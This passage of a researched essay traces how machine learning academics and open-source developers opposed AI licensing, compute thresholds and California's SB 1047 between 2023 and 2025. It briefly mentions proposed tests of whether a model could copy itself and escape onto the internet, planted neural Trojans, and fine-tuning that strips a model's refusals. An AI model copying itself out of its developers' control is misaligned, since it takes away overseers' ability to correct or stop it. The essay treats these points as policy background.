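# The backlash of machine learning academics and open-source developers against AI safety regulation, 2023 to 2025

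## Who were the two sides, and what did they want from each other before 2023?

Between 2023 and 2025, lawmakers in several countries considered rules for the most capable AI systems. People who feared that such systems might one day cause a catastrophe had pressed for some of those rules: government licences for advanced models, legal duties tied to the amount of computing used in training, and a California bill, SB 1047. The technology industry objected, and so did many university researchers in machine learning (the branch of computer science that produced modern AI) and many programmers who build AI software and give it away. These researchers and programmers often said the rules would amount to a ban on open-source AI. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

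The academics in this fight were people whom the other side had been courting for years.

Safety advocates are people and organisations that press for action against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They do not all want the same thing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, criticised that letter for lacking "technical nuance" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Two months later he signed a different warning about extinction.

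The other groups were just as mixed. Academic researchers build their careers by publishing at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Open-source developers use platforms such as Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for anyone to download. Among the large firms, Meta published its main models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their best ones on their own servers. Some people belonged to several groups. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, led AI research at Meta and held a university post.

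Academics were on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, became the best-known scientists on the safety side. Safety research also relies on open models, because researchers cannot study a model's internals if its owner only lets them send it questions. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, which opposed the bill, called open-source AI essential to safety research and to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Open-source developers did not oppose regulation in principle. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he shared the bill's aim of making developers accountable, but that its drafters had misunderstood who trains models. Public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train them.

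### Weights, compute and licences

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with a piece of text to produce more text. Training sets the weights. When OpenAI sells access to a model, customers send text to its servers and get text back. OpenAI keeps the weights, so it can watch for abuse, change the model or cut a customer off. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, anyone who accepted its terms could download the weights, and Meta had no way to recall the copies. Models released this way are called open-weight. People also loosely call them "open source", although strict definitions of that phrase require more, such as a licence without limits on use.

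Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples and at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital can fine-tune an open model to read clinical notes, and someone else can use the same procedure to remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Anyone writing a law about open models therefore has to decide who is responsible for a modified copy, and much of the later dispute was about this question. The original developer may never see the copy, and the authorities may never find the person who modified it.

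Engineers measure the computing that goes into training in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. For a standard language model the total comes to roughly six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Two of the six go on running the text through the model and four on working out how each parameter should change. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

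6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

SB 1047 set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 120 times as much. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. It is only a rough measure of danger, since engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which developers have legal duties, such as testing the model. A compute cap is an amount that nobody may exceed, at least not without permission. Under licensing, a developer needs government approval before training or releasing a model. It matters which of these an advocate proposed, because a researcher who could accept safety tests above a very high threshold might still find licensing intolerable.

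### How safety advocates courted researchers

For most of its short history, the AI safety field kept to itself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, perhaps losing some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. By 2021, some of these researchers wanted to rejoin academia.

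Dan Hendrycks, then finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, wrote the 2021 paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with three colleagues for a machine learning audience. Discussing the paper, he said that over a third of the field should work on safety problems. Discussion of these problems could not stay inside effective altruism, the small charitable movement from which many safety advocates came.

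Researchers wanted little or nothing in return, because they had barely heard of the people trying to win them over. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, found this in the interviews behind Gates (2022), *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. Gates sent cold emails to researchers, paid them for 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom, and laid out reasons to worry about the long-term risks of AI. Gates published eleven transcripts and conducted 86 further interviews for an academic study. Six of the eleven interviewees had recent papers at NeurIPS or ICML. Gates picked the other five, who were generally more senior, because their opinions on safety seemed especially useful to hear. Those five had thought unusually hard about the subject, but most of the people in the larger sample had not heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

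Gates's advice was as much about how to treat researchers as about what to argue. Gates worried that young effective altruists pictured researchers as a crowd of impressionable people much like themselves. Established scientists already have a worked-out view of the world, and fitting a new idea into it takes a real dialogue with one person at a time. Gates compared this to therapy, where the relationship helps in ways that reasoning cannot.

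Marius Hobbhahn came to similar conclusions from within academia, as a doctoral student in machine learning at Tübingen. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) drew on between 100 and 200 conversations, some of them over a poster he showed at two gatherings of European doctoral students. Most people were friendlier than he had expected. They took him less seriously if he opened with extinction, but got interested if he opened with a technical problem, such as the fact that nobody can see why a neural network does what it does. He advised his readers to avoid alarmism, send papers instead of blog posts, explain the problem without trying to convert anyone, and respect academics' need for publications. He thought it was reasonable to show a student who already worked on neural networks a way into interpretability, but not to tell a doctoral student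 to drop everything for AI alignment.

Professors and postdocs dismissed Hobbhahn most readily. He suggested that this was because their standing depended on their current field, they outranked him, and they had watched earlier waves of AI hype collapse. He had spoken to only a handful of professors and warned readers not to rely on this finding. The gap matters because professors' names later carried weight on open letters.

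One commenter argued that if advocates avoid talking about existential risk, academics will keep misunderstanding what the field is about. Hobbhahn replied that he only advised against starting with it, and that in many of his conversations he got to the subject after half an hour.

Hendrycks had gone further in print with *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts he wrote with Thomas Woodside for readers who already worried about existential risk. In the fifth post, they explained that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had not discussed existential risk in full because much of its academic audience would not have been receptive. They then went through many of the same research problems again, this time giving existential risk as a reason to work on them. Scientists often present the same work differently to different audiences, and Hendrycks and Woodside explained their reasons publicly.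 Still, a researcher who took up one of those problems after reading only the paper would have learned only part of the motivation behind it.

The sequence also gives advice on how not to alienate researchers. Hendrycks, who two years later was one of the most prominent backers of SB 1047, wrote with Woodside that most top AI researchers had no sympathy for safety. Money would not win them over, since many had turned down higher pay to stay in academia, but interesting, well-defined problems might. Top researchers tended to think well of technology and to dismiss complaints about its dangers, especially from people who had contributed little to the field, so anyone who wanted credibility should contribute a great deal for every complaint. Hendrycks and Woodside also warned that overly extreme outreach to the general public could turn the research community against safety altogether.

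### The Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks put this programme into practice through the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that he directs. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with ties to effective altruism, supported CAIS. In an early job advertisement, Oliver Z of CAIS described its mission as promoting safety and concern about existential risk in the wider machine learning community until most of its members knew the arguments.

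CAIS went about this by offering researchers things they already valued. In 2022 it ran a workshop at NeurIPS and a competition there to detect neural Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. The workshop had a planned budget of about $110,000, nearly all of it for prizes, and some went to researchers who added an analysis of existential risk to their paper's appendix.

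Computing was the more valuable gift. University laboratories cannot easily afford to run large models, and in February 2023 CAIS began lending them a cluster for safety research at no charge. The cluster had 256 A100s, the Nvidia chips then standard for such work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page. By November of that year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) reported, about 200 people had used it on 63 projects and produced 32 papers. Of the laboratories that answered a CAIS survey, 70% said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster. Those laboratories had reason to answer favourably because they had received free computing, but 32 papers in under a year is solid evidence that researchers wanted what CAIS offered. About 300 researchers also attended each of the two safety socials that CAIS helped to organise at ICML and NeurIPS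 in 2023.

CAIS then asked researchers to sign a 22-word sentence, published on 30 May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed. CAIS had first shown the text to a few eminent experts, including Hinton, and it then spread to staff at the big AI companies. Hendrycks kept it short so that people who disagreed about the particular dangers and the remedies could still sign. He told Roose that listing 30 proposed interventions would have diluted the message.

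The statement was very effective at building a coalition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, the computer security scholar Dawn Song, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. CAIS pointed out that no leader from Meta, the company best known for releasing model weights, had signed, and CIO Dive found nobody from Hugging Face, the platform where people share them. Both absences came a year before the fight over SB 1047. The linguist Emily Bender objected on different grounds, saying that people should worry about the harm companies were already doing rather than "Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films.

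The one-sentence statement was easy to sign because it left out policy, and signing it committed nobody to any particular law. But it appeared in the same month that Altman asked the US Senate for regulation, when he was also voicing support for government licences, and a suspicious reader could easily conflate the statement with his proposals.

CAIS also wanted regulation. In its review of 2023, it wrote that its mission required both "research and regulation" soon. It listed the extinction statement and a regulatory framework it had proposed to a US federal agency under advocacy, and the cluster and conference socials under field-building. The Center for AI Safety (2024) reported that in 2024 it launched a separate body, the CAIS Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, called the fund the center's lobbying arm. In California, a sponsor in this sense is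 an outside group that champions a bill and often helps write it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee named two other sponsors, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice.

A professor who disliked SB 1047 could trace the bill back to CAIS, which had lent her students their computers. CAIS had concealed nothing, and plenty of scientific societies both fund research and lobby. But the goodwill it had earned by supporting researchers now depended partly on what they thought of the bill. Hobbhahn's attention also moved toward policy. About a year after his post, he noted that he had not talked to many academics since, and had talked to more and more lawmakers and journalists.

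### Main events, 2023 to 2025

- May 2023: Altman calls for AI regulation in Senate testimony, and proposals to license advanced models gain attention.
- 30 May 2023: CAIS publishes its statement on extinction risk.
- October 2023: President Biden issues an executive order on AI, which includes safety testing.
- February to May 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, and the California Senate passes it by 32 votes to 1.
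- 28 August 2024: The Assembly passes the bill, a "watershed moment" to its co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024).
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- July 2025: Wiener expands a new bill, SB 53, with a different set of sponsors; Encode AI (2025) does not list the CAIS Action Fund among them.
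- September 2025: The legislature passes SB 53, which centres on transparency, and Newsom signs it.

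## Why did researchers object to licensing advanced models?

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before CAIS published its statement on extinction, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to require licences for the most capable AI models. When Senator John Kennedy asked the three witnesses to suggest two or three rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests, for instance of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet.

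Altman was thinking of future artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, and did not think existing models needed licences. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and a few other leading companies. He did not want to slow down start-ups, independent researchers or open-source projects, though they might still need some rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, mostly through existing agencies.

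In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons why the most capable models needed their own rules: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model often fail, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. The paper recommended safety standards, reports to the government on what developers were building, and a way to make developers comply.

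"Frontier AI Regulation", published in 2023, discussed licensing alongside voluntary certification and a regulator that could fine companies. The authors thought licensing suitable only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that licences for the models of 2023 could burden developers too heavily. It is therefore inaccurate to call the paper a proposal to license AI, but critics had some reason to read it that way. The authors expected self-regulation to fall short, spent more space on licences than on either alternative, and concluded that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action".

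Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley went further on 8 September. In an outline from Blumenthal's office, they called for licences for companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", a category that included a model already on the market for six months. The Center for AI Policy, a safety group, endorsed the proposal in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but Congress never enacted the scheme.

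### How a licence would work

A licensing law has to specify who must apply. Altman told the senators that a compute threshold would be the easiest test, but that he would prefer a list of abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law. Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a license, and also included models of any size for high-risk uses such as face recognition.

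Licences also differ in when a company needs approval. Under a deployment licence, a company can train its model freely but needs approval before releasing it widely, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. Under a development licence, it needs permission before training the model. Researchers find this far more intrusive because they would need an official's consent to run an experiment. Anderljung and colleagues thought a development licence might be a useful addition, since someone could steal a model before its release, and companies use models internally long before customers see them. They pointed out that American law already requires permits for experimental aircraft and requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs to register with the government.

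To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it could protect its weights from thieves, that it kept a record of safety incidents, and that it had assessed the risks of the next training run. For deployment, the paper's safety standards would require tests for dangerous abilities, tests of whether the model reliably did what its users and developers intended, and scrutiny by outside experts. The results would place the model in one of four tiers:

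- If severe harm was extremely unlikely, the developer could release the model without special restrictions.
- If the tests left real uncertainty, the developer would watch the model closely for a period such as 12 months and keep the weights from high-risk parties.
- If the model had both safe and very dangerous uses, the developer would add safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning.
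- If nobody could reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer would keep the model off the market and consider deleting it.

The senators' conditions were similar but less detailed: risk management, testing before deployment, controls on data, and incident reporting. An independent body would grant the licences and audit the companies. Altman also wanted a new agency, while Anderljung and colleagues left open who should be in charge. American courts would also influence how licensing worked. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may protect some aspects of models without ruling out regulation. It also concludes that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Without that definition, an agency that revoked a licence could expect a lawsuit.

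None of the three proposals contained a plan for weights that were already public and could not be recalled. When Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week. Anderljung and colleagues called open-source models an important public good, but thought it might be prudent to hold back future releases of dangerous frontier models until developers could show that release was safe. Because someone could train an open model further until it crossed a compute threshold, they also raised the possibility of minimal requirements for open models at a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. A hundredth of their example threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is 10²⁴, only slightly more than Meta used for the largest Llama 2. The senators did not mention open weights, but they wanted to restrict transfers of advanced models to China and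 Russia, which is hard to reconcile with letting anyone in the world download them.

### Howard's case against exclusive access

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the free online course fast.ai, had taught many people to build neural networks. Two of the authors of *Frontier AI Regulation* gave him a draft to criticise, and a third, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his objections. Safety advocates later disputed online whether the paper had alienated him needlessly. His review grew into a long essay. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, accepted for the sake of argument that AI might become the most powerful technology in history, and argued that in that case licensing would be a disaster:

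1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that a person who has the weights will never use them to do harm.
2. A government that insists on safe models must therefore keep the weights from the public and let people use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. Whoever holds the weights can do much more than a customer can. They can fine-tune the model, study its internals and use it to build a better one.
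4. If AI becomes enormously powerful, this advantage becomes enormous too, and people who want power will do whatever they can to get it.

Howard concluded that licensing would leave the technology to large companies, governments and thieves, who might become more powerful than any state. His title refers to the Enlightenment. He argued that societies became safer and richer when they stopped reserving education and the vote for an elite, and he wanted the public to be trusted with AI in the same way.

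Howard's second premise is the weak point because he took "ensuring" safety to mean guaranteeing it. The paper proposed restrictions that depended on the assessed risk, and it allowed models in the lowest tier to be released as open source. Howard was right about the third tier, though. Identity checks and limits on fine-tuning only work while the developer keeps the weights, so an open model could never meet those conditions, however carefully its developers had trained it.

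Howard also argued that controlling models leads to surveillance. He pointed out that gamers own the same kind of chips that AI companies use, and that volunteers could connect their computers over the internet to train a model together. To stop them, a government would have to monitor personal computers, which Shavit had himself written would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". But this objection matters only if volunteers can keep up with a data centre, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Howard cited early research on training over the internet, but no frontier model trained that way. For the largest models of 2023, an agency could have monitored a few companies and their data centres without monitoring personal computers.

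He wanted to regulate the use of models rather than their development. Under his proposal, a hospital that connects a model to its equipment would be responsible for the result, and anyone who attaches AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He reasoned that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity" because a model cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay, where he stresses how easily people can copy and steal weights. If theft is that easy, a company creates a hazard as soon as it trains a dangerous model, even if it never plans to release it.

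Howard expected openness to make people safer because most people are not criminals. With full access to the best models, the world's experts in security and biology could find threats and counter them. This works well for software, where one person can discover a flaw and the vendor can send a fix to every customer within days. It works much less well when a model is far more useful for attack than for defence. Suppose a million people can download a model and ten of them, or one in 100,000, want to start an epidemic with it. If each has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To reduce that risk to 1%, the other 999,990 people would have to cut each attacker's chance from 5% to about 0.1%.

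Howard replied to this sort of worry by proposing to protect the places where the harm would happen, for example by securing the machines that print DNA. He thought this a big job, but a much smaller one than controlling the world's computers. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted DNA suppliers to screen orders. Howard further argued that determined attackers would steal the weights anyway, while the rest of society would lack the tools to defend itself. Whether attackers could do so depends on how well companies guard their models, which is why Anderljung and colleagues suggested making security a condition of a development licence.

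If attack really is much easier than defence, Howard's case for publishing the strongest models fails. But his warning about power gets stronger, because a company that keeps such a model to itself is the only one with that weapon. Under the paper's fourth tier, the company could not deploy a model that dangerous, but it would not necessarily have to give the model up.

Howard also thought there was no hurry, relying on a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. Progress since 2023 has made that figure very hard to defend.

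### Could anyone enforce a licence?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had published a shorter and more practical objection in June, titled *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that criminals will not apply for licences, so a government would have to find unlicensed training runs by monitoring data centres. That might work while training is expensive, but the cost keeps falling, which increases the number of people the government has to watch.

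Kapoor and Narayanan noted that training an image classifier to the same level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same path, one that cost $100 million, Howard's estimate for GPT-4, would cost about $10 million after a little over four years. Their other example was Falcon, then one of the best open models, which its developers trained on 384 Nvidia chips over 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices Kapoor and Narayanan quoted, from $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that training would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate of under $1 million assumes a price near the bottom of the range. Thousands of companies could afford even the higher figure.

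They concluded that licensing would buy "a few years of time" at most, and the arithmetic supports this. If the regulator keeps the compute threshold where it is, better algorithms will let people build equally dangerous models below it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold to compensate, but this would subject more developers, including smaller ones, to licensing, leading to the growing surveillance that Kapoor and Narayanan predicted.

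A delay of a few years could still be very valuable if governments used it to prepare, for instance by screening DNA orders and repairing vulnerable software. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that once millions of people could afford to train frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how the models were used and build up defences. So the two papers differed less on the economics than on the value of a delay, which depends on how bad the harm would be.

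Kapoor and Narayanan were mainly worried about what would happen if licensing left a handful of companies supplying everyone's AI. Thousands of apps would share the same security flaws. A job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected by every employer's software. Those few companies would also decide what chatbots could say, influence users' opinions and gain more power over policy. These are real risks, but Kapoor and Narayanan did not weigh them against the catastrophes that licensing was supposed to prevent.

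Their two main claims, that licences couldn't be enforced and that they would shut out competitors, could both be true, because licences might stop only the people who obey the law. A university or a start-up would apply for a licence or give up, while a criminal group or a foreign government would carry on without one. Licensing could then reduce competition among legitimate developers without doing much about the dangerous ones. How bad this would be depends on the cost of training, since few criminals in 2023 could have spent $100 million on a training run without attracting attention.

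Other academics had practical doubts about licensing. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a single AI "super-regulator" would overlap and conflict with the many agencies that already had authority over AI, and that a term such as "dangerous capabilities" was hard to turn into a workable rule. It proposed instead that companies report harmful incidents and submit to outside audits, so that the government could learn about the risks without a large new staff. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard scholar of the FDA, and Carson Ezell judged that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically. A pill is a distinct product with a definite use, but it is hard to say what the product is with a frontier model, and nobody knows enough about the possible harms to estimate their likelihood. Neither objection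 depends on anyone's motives, and a researcher could accept both and still worry about catastrophe.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Many critics talked about motives. One accusation was regulatory capture, meaning that established firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist whose online courses have introduced many people to machine learning, made this accusation in a November 2023 newsletter, *Keep Open Source Free!* Ng (2023) wrote that "some companies that would rather not compete with open-source" were exaggerating the risks of AI, as were some nonprofits and individuals, and that this gave legislators an excuse to pass rules that would hamper open source.

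Yann LeCun made the charge of exaggeration on social media, but not in the written statement he submitted to the Senate in September 2023 as Meta's chief AI scientist. In that statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) argued that it was better to develop AI openly than "behind closed doors by a handful of companies", though he added that not every model should be open.

The charge combines two claims, one better supported than the other. The first, that leading firms would gain from licensing, is plausible, and people who favoured licensing admitted it. Marcus told the senators that heavy rules might "keep out the little players" while achieving nothing. Hawley said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Altman also gave critics some material at the hearing when Kennedy asked whether anyone was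 qualified to run the new system and he offered to send names. Brad Smith, the president of OpenAI's main backer, Microsoft, soon made a similar call for licensing, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*.

The other claim is that the firms exaggerated the danger to get these rules. This concerns what people privately believed, and there is little public evidence for it. Altman proposed exempting small developers, though a company hoping to look reasonable might do the same. He told Kennedy that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but he ran the company and had reason to want it to succeed. Ng's theory also fits poorly with his own newsletter, where he reported that talk of extinction mostly made senior American officials roll their eyes and that they worried about disinformation instead. At least in Washington, the fear of extinction does not seem to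 have helped legislators much in justifying these rules.

Altman's later conduct fits more than one explanation. When he testified before the Senate again in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his 2023 proposal for a licensing agency. People who had doubted his sincerity could feel vindicated. But a company that saw licences as protection from competitors had good reason to keep asking for them. The simplest explanation is that Altman adapted to a government that had lost interest in regulation, which suggests that neither fear of catastrophe nor hope of a protected market influenced his policy very strongly.

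Capture does not explain well why people with no AI models to sell supported licensing. Marcus wanted OpenAI to reveal what it had trained GPT-4 on and to let independent scientists examine its systems, neither of which would have protected the company. The executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body to "license AI software", as CSET later recalled. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, of whom four listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft. Howard added that many of the others worked for organisations funded by investors in OpenAI and Google. Those ties are a good reason to read the paper critically, but they do not explain why it lists capture among the dangers of its own proposals, or why its authors invited Howard to attack it.

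Ng included nonprofits and individuals in his accusation without saying what they stood to gain. A better version of the charge would not require them to gain anything, because professors may sincerely fear a catastrophe while a company profits from the rule they recommend. Economists call this pattern "Baptists and bootleggers", because Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction and bootleggers supported them for the money. In such cases the rule needs careful drafting, and the professors' reasons still deserve an answer.

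The critics also had commercial interests. LeCun's employer gave away its models and would have needed licences for future ones. Ng ran AI Fund, which invests in start-ups, and his newsletter disclosed that an AI Fund company had helped make the course he was advertising. These interests are not a reason to dismiss their arguments, and the same is true for people on the other side.

### What licensing's supporters said about power

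Anderljung and colleagues conceded that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to grant them. To reduce these risks, they proposed that governments could subsidise smaller applicants, act against firms that abused a dominant position, and support wide access to low-risk systems. Regulators could hire independent experts, consult many different groups, rotate their staff, and make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. The senators' outline included strict rules on conflicts of interest for the same reason. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, doubted that rules would be enough. He told the witnesses at the May hearing that "you guys will run circles around" a new agency if it lacked money and scientific expertise.

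Supporters of licensing could also point out that frontier AI was already concentrated. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and he saw some benefit in this because the government would have fewer developers to watch. Howard described the same trend. Google had more data than anyone else, designed its own chips and ran its own data centres, and it had gained these advantages without licensing. On this view, licensing would slightly increase a concentration caused mostly by the cost of training.

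Published weights, though, let open-source developers avoid that cost. A university that could never spend $100 million on training could download a model that Meta had paid for, study it and adapt it. A licence that kept the strongest weights private would end that access, and most of the proposed remedies would not restore it. Competition law can restrain a dominant company's prices and mergers, but it does not normally oblige the company to publish its model. Anderljung and colleagues did suggest that governments lend academics computing power and that companies give outside testers generous access. That might be enough for a safety researcher with a particular experiment in mind, but she would still need permission from a company or an agency, and the proposal offered nothing to a programmer who wanted to build a product.

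## Did safety organisations propose to ban open-source AI or cap computing?

In 2023 a handful of safety groups backed rules that would have stopped developers from publishing, or even training, models as good as the best open ones of the day. Other groups did not want such rules. For years, people arguing about this misunderstood each other, partly because they used "ban" to mean very different rules.

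The best-known list of these proposals comes from a January 2024 essay by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, carried by Ben's Bites (2024). 1a3orn had several times seen someone who runs open models complain that safety groups want to ban them, and someone else reply that this is a myth because the groups only want to restrict a few future models. 1a3orn called the reply false, arguing that many groups had backed rules that would have outlawed the release of models already in use, and that even more had wanted to hold open models at roughly their existing level.

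A rule can ban the publication of model weights explicitly or in effect. A duty to recall a faulty model is a ban in effect, because nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied its weights. A duty to test a model or write a report about it only costs money, which Meta can easily spend and a university may not have.

### The Center for AI Safety's low threshold

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. CAIS sent in proposed rules for "powerful AI systems". According to 1a3orn, who quoted the definition, a system would qualify if it met any one of several tests, with these figures as examples:

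- its developer used 10²³ FLOP to train it
- it had 80 billion parameters
- it scored above 70% on MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. Random guessing scores 25%. Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, had led the team that created the exam.

These figures were low even for 2023. Three years earlier, OpenAI had trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, using roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. CAIS nevertheless wrote that its rules would cover only a small fraction of AI development.

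The Center for AI Safety gave a similar impression in its *AI Safety Newsletter #12*. It said that its submission supported licensing, and that start-ups and open-source developers "would likely be unaffected" because current proposals covered only a few systems such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM. That was a fair account of what Altman had told the Senate, but it does not fit a threshold that GPT-3 would have crossed.

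It is harder to say whether CAIS's rules amounted to a ban. 1a3orn asserted that they did, without listing the duties. The newsletter mentions some that a licence could require: security strong enough to keep adversaries from stealing the model, gradual deployment, plans for responding to incidents, and internal review of dangerous research before publication. A developer who released a model's weights openly could still write the plans and hold the reviews, but could not keep the weights from adversaries or deploy the model gradually once anyone could download it. If a regulator had enforced those two conditions strictly, the rules would have amounted to a ban, as 1a3orn claimed. However, CAIS was making suggestions to an agency and had not drafted a statute.

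1a3orn also wrote that the threshold would have covered Meta's Llama 2. That is true of the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but the smallest version, with 7 billion, took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train and would have fallen just below the threshold.

The MMLU test could have covered much smaller developers than the other two. Hobbyists had already fine-tuned Llama 2 to score above 70%, so someone who spent a modest sum improving a public model could have become the legal developer of a "powerful AI system". The parameter count had a different flaw, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. A model that has 100 billion parameters but uses 10 billion at a time takes only 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP to train on a trillion tokens. It would have fallen under the rules because of its size, despite using less computing than the smallest Llama 2.

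### The Center for AI Policy changes its numbers

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which is unrelated to CAIS, opened in Washington in August 2023. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) proposed a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware and license advanced systems. Developers would also face strict liability, so they would pay for certain harms even if they had been careful. Thomas Larsen, the group's executive director, called the aim a "stop button for AI".

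The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) first defined frontier AI to include any model that scored 70% on the MMLU benchmark or was trained on more than a trillion tokens. A critic commenting on CAIP's launch announcement (Center for AI Policy, 2023) pointed out that the token threshold covered nearly every language model of the previous six months, including Llama, Falcon, Qwen and StarCoder. CAIP had claimed that its plan would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Another commenter objected that this might be true only because most developers do not work on language models, and that the plan would heavily burden the volunteers and nonprofits who do.

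Larsen quickly made concessions. He dropped the token test, promised to exempt existing open models, and planned a system of tiers in which developers in the lower ones would report to the government without needing a licence. Clearly harmless models would get a fast-track exemption. He kept his main demand, that the government be able to refuse permission well before a model could cause a catastrophe, although he thought that probably no existing model could. CAIP had set its threshold at 70% on MMLU because Llama 2 scored 68.9%. Larsen thought it pointless to regulate weaker models when anyone could use Llama 2 instead, whereas a stronger open model might give somebody a base for building something dangerous.

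Larsen also argued that if governments one day agreed to halt AI progress worldwide, people who ignored the halt could still build on the best open model available. The better that model was, the less the halt would achieve. This is an argument for holding open models at their existing level even if none of them is dangerous yet. Larsen accepted that implication, writing that he wanted to "prevent future extensions of the bar".

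By January 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had raised its thresholds. 1a3orn reports an interview in which the group put models above 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 85% on MMLU, in a high-risk category that developers would not be allowed to open-source. This is the clearest explicit ban on 1a3orn's list. It would not have covered Llama 2 or its fine-tuned descendants, and no open model had reached 85% at the time. CAIP later published two complete model bills, neither of which Congress enacted. The first was the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of April 2024, whose announcement Zvi reproduces in *RTFB*, and the second came out in 2025.

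### Recall, approval and elimination

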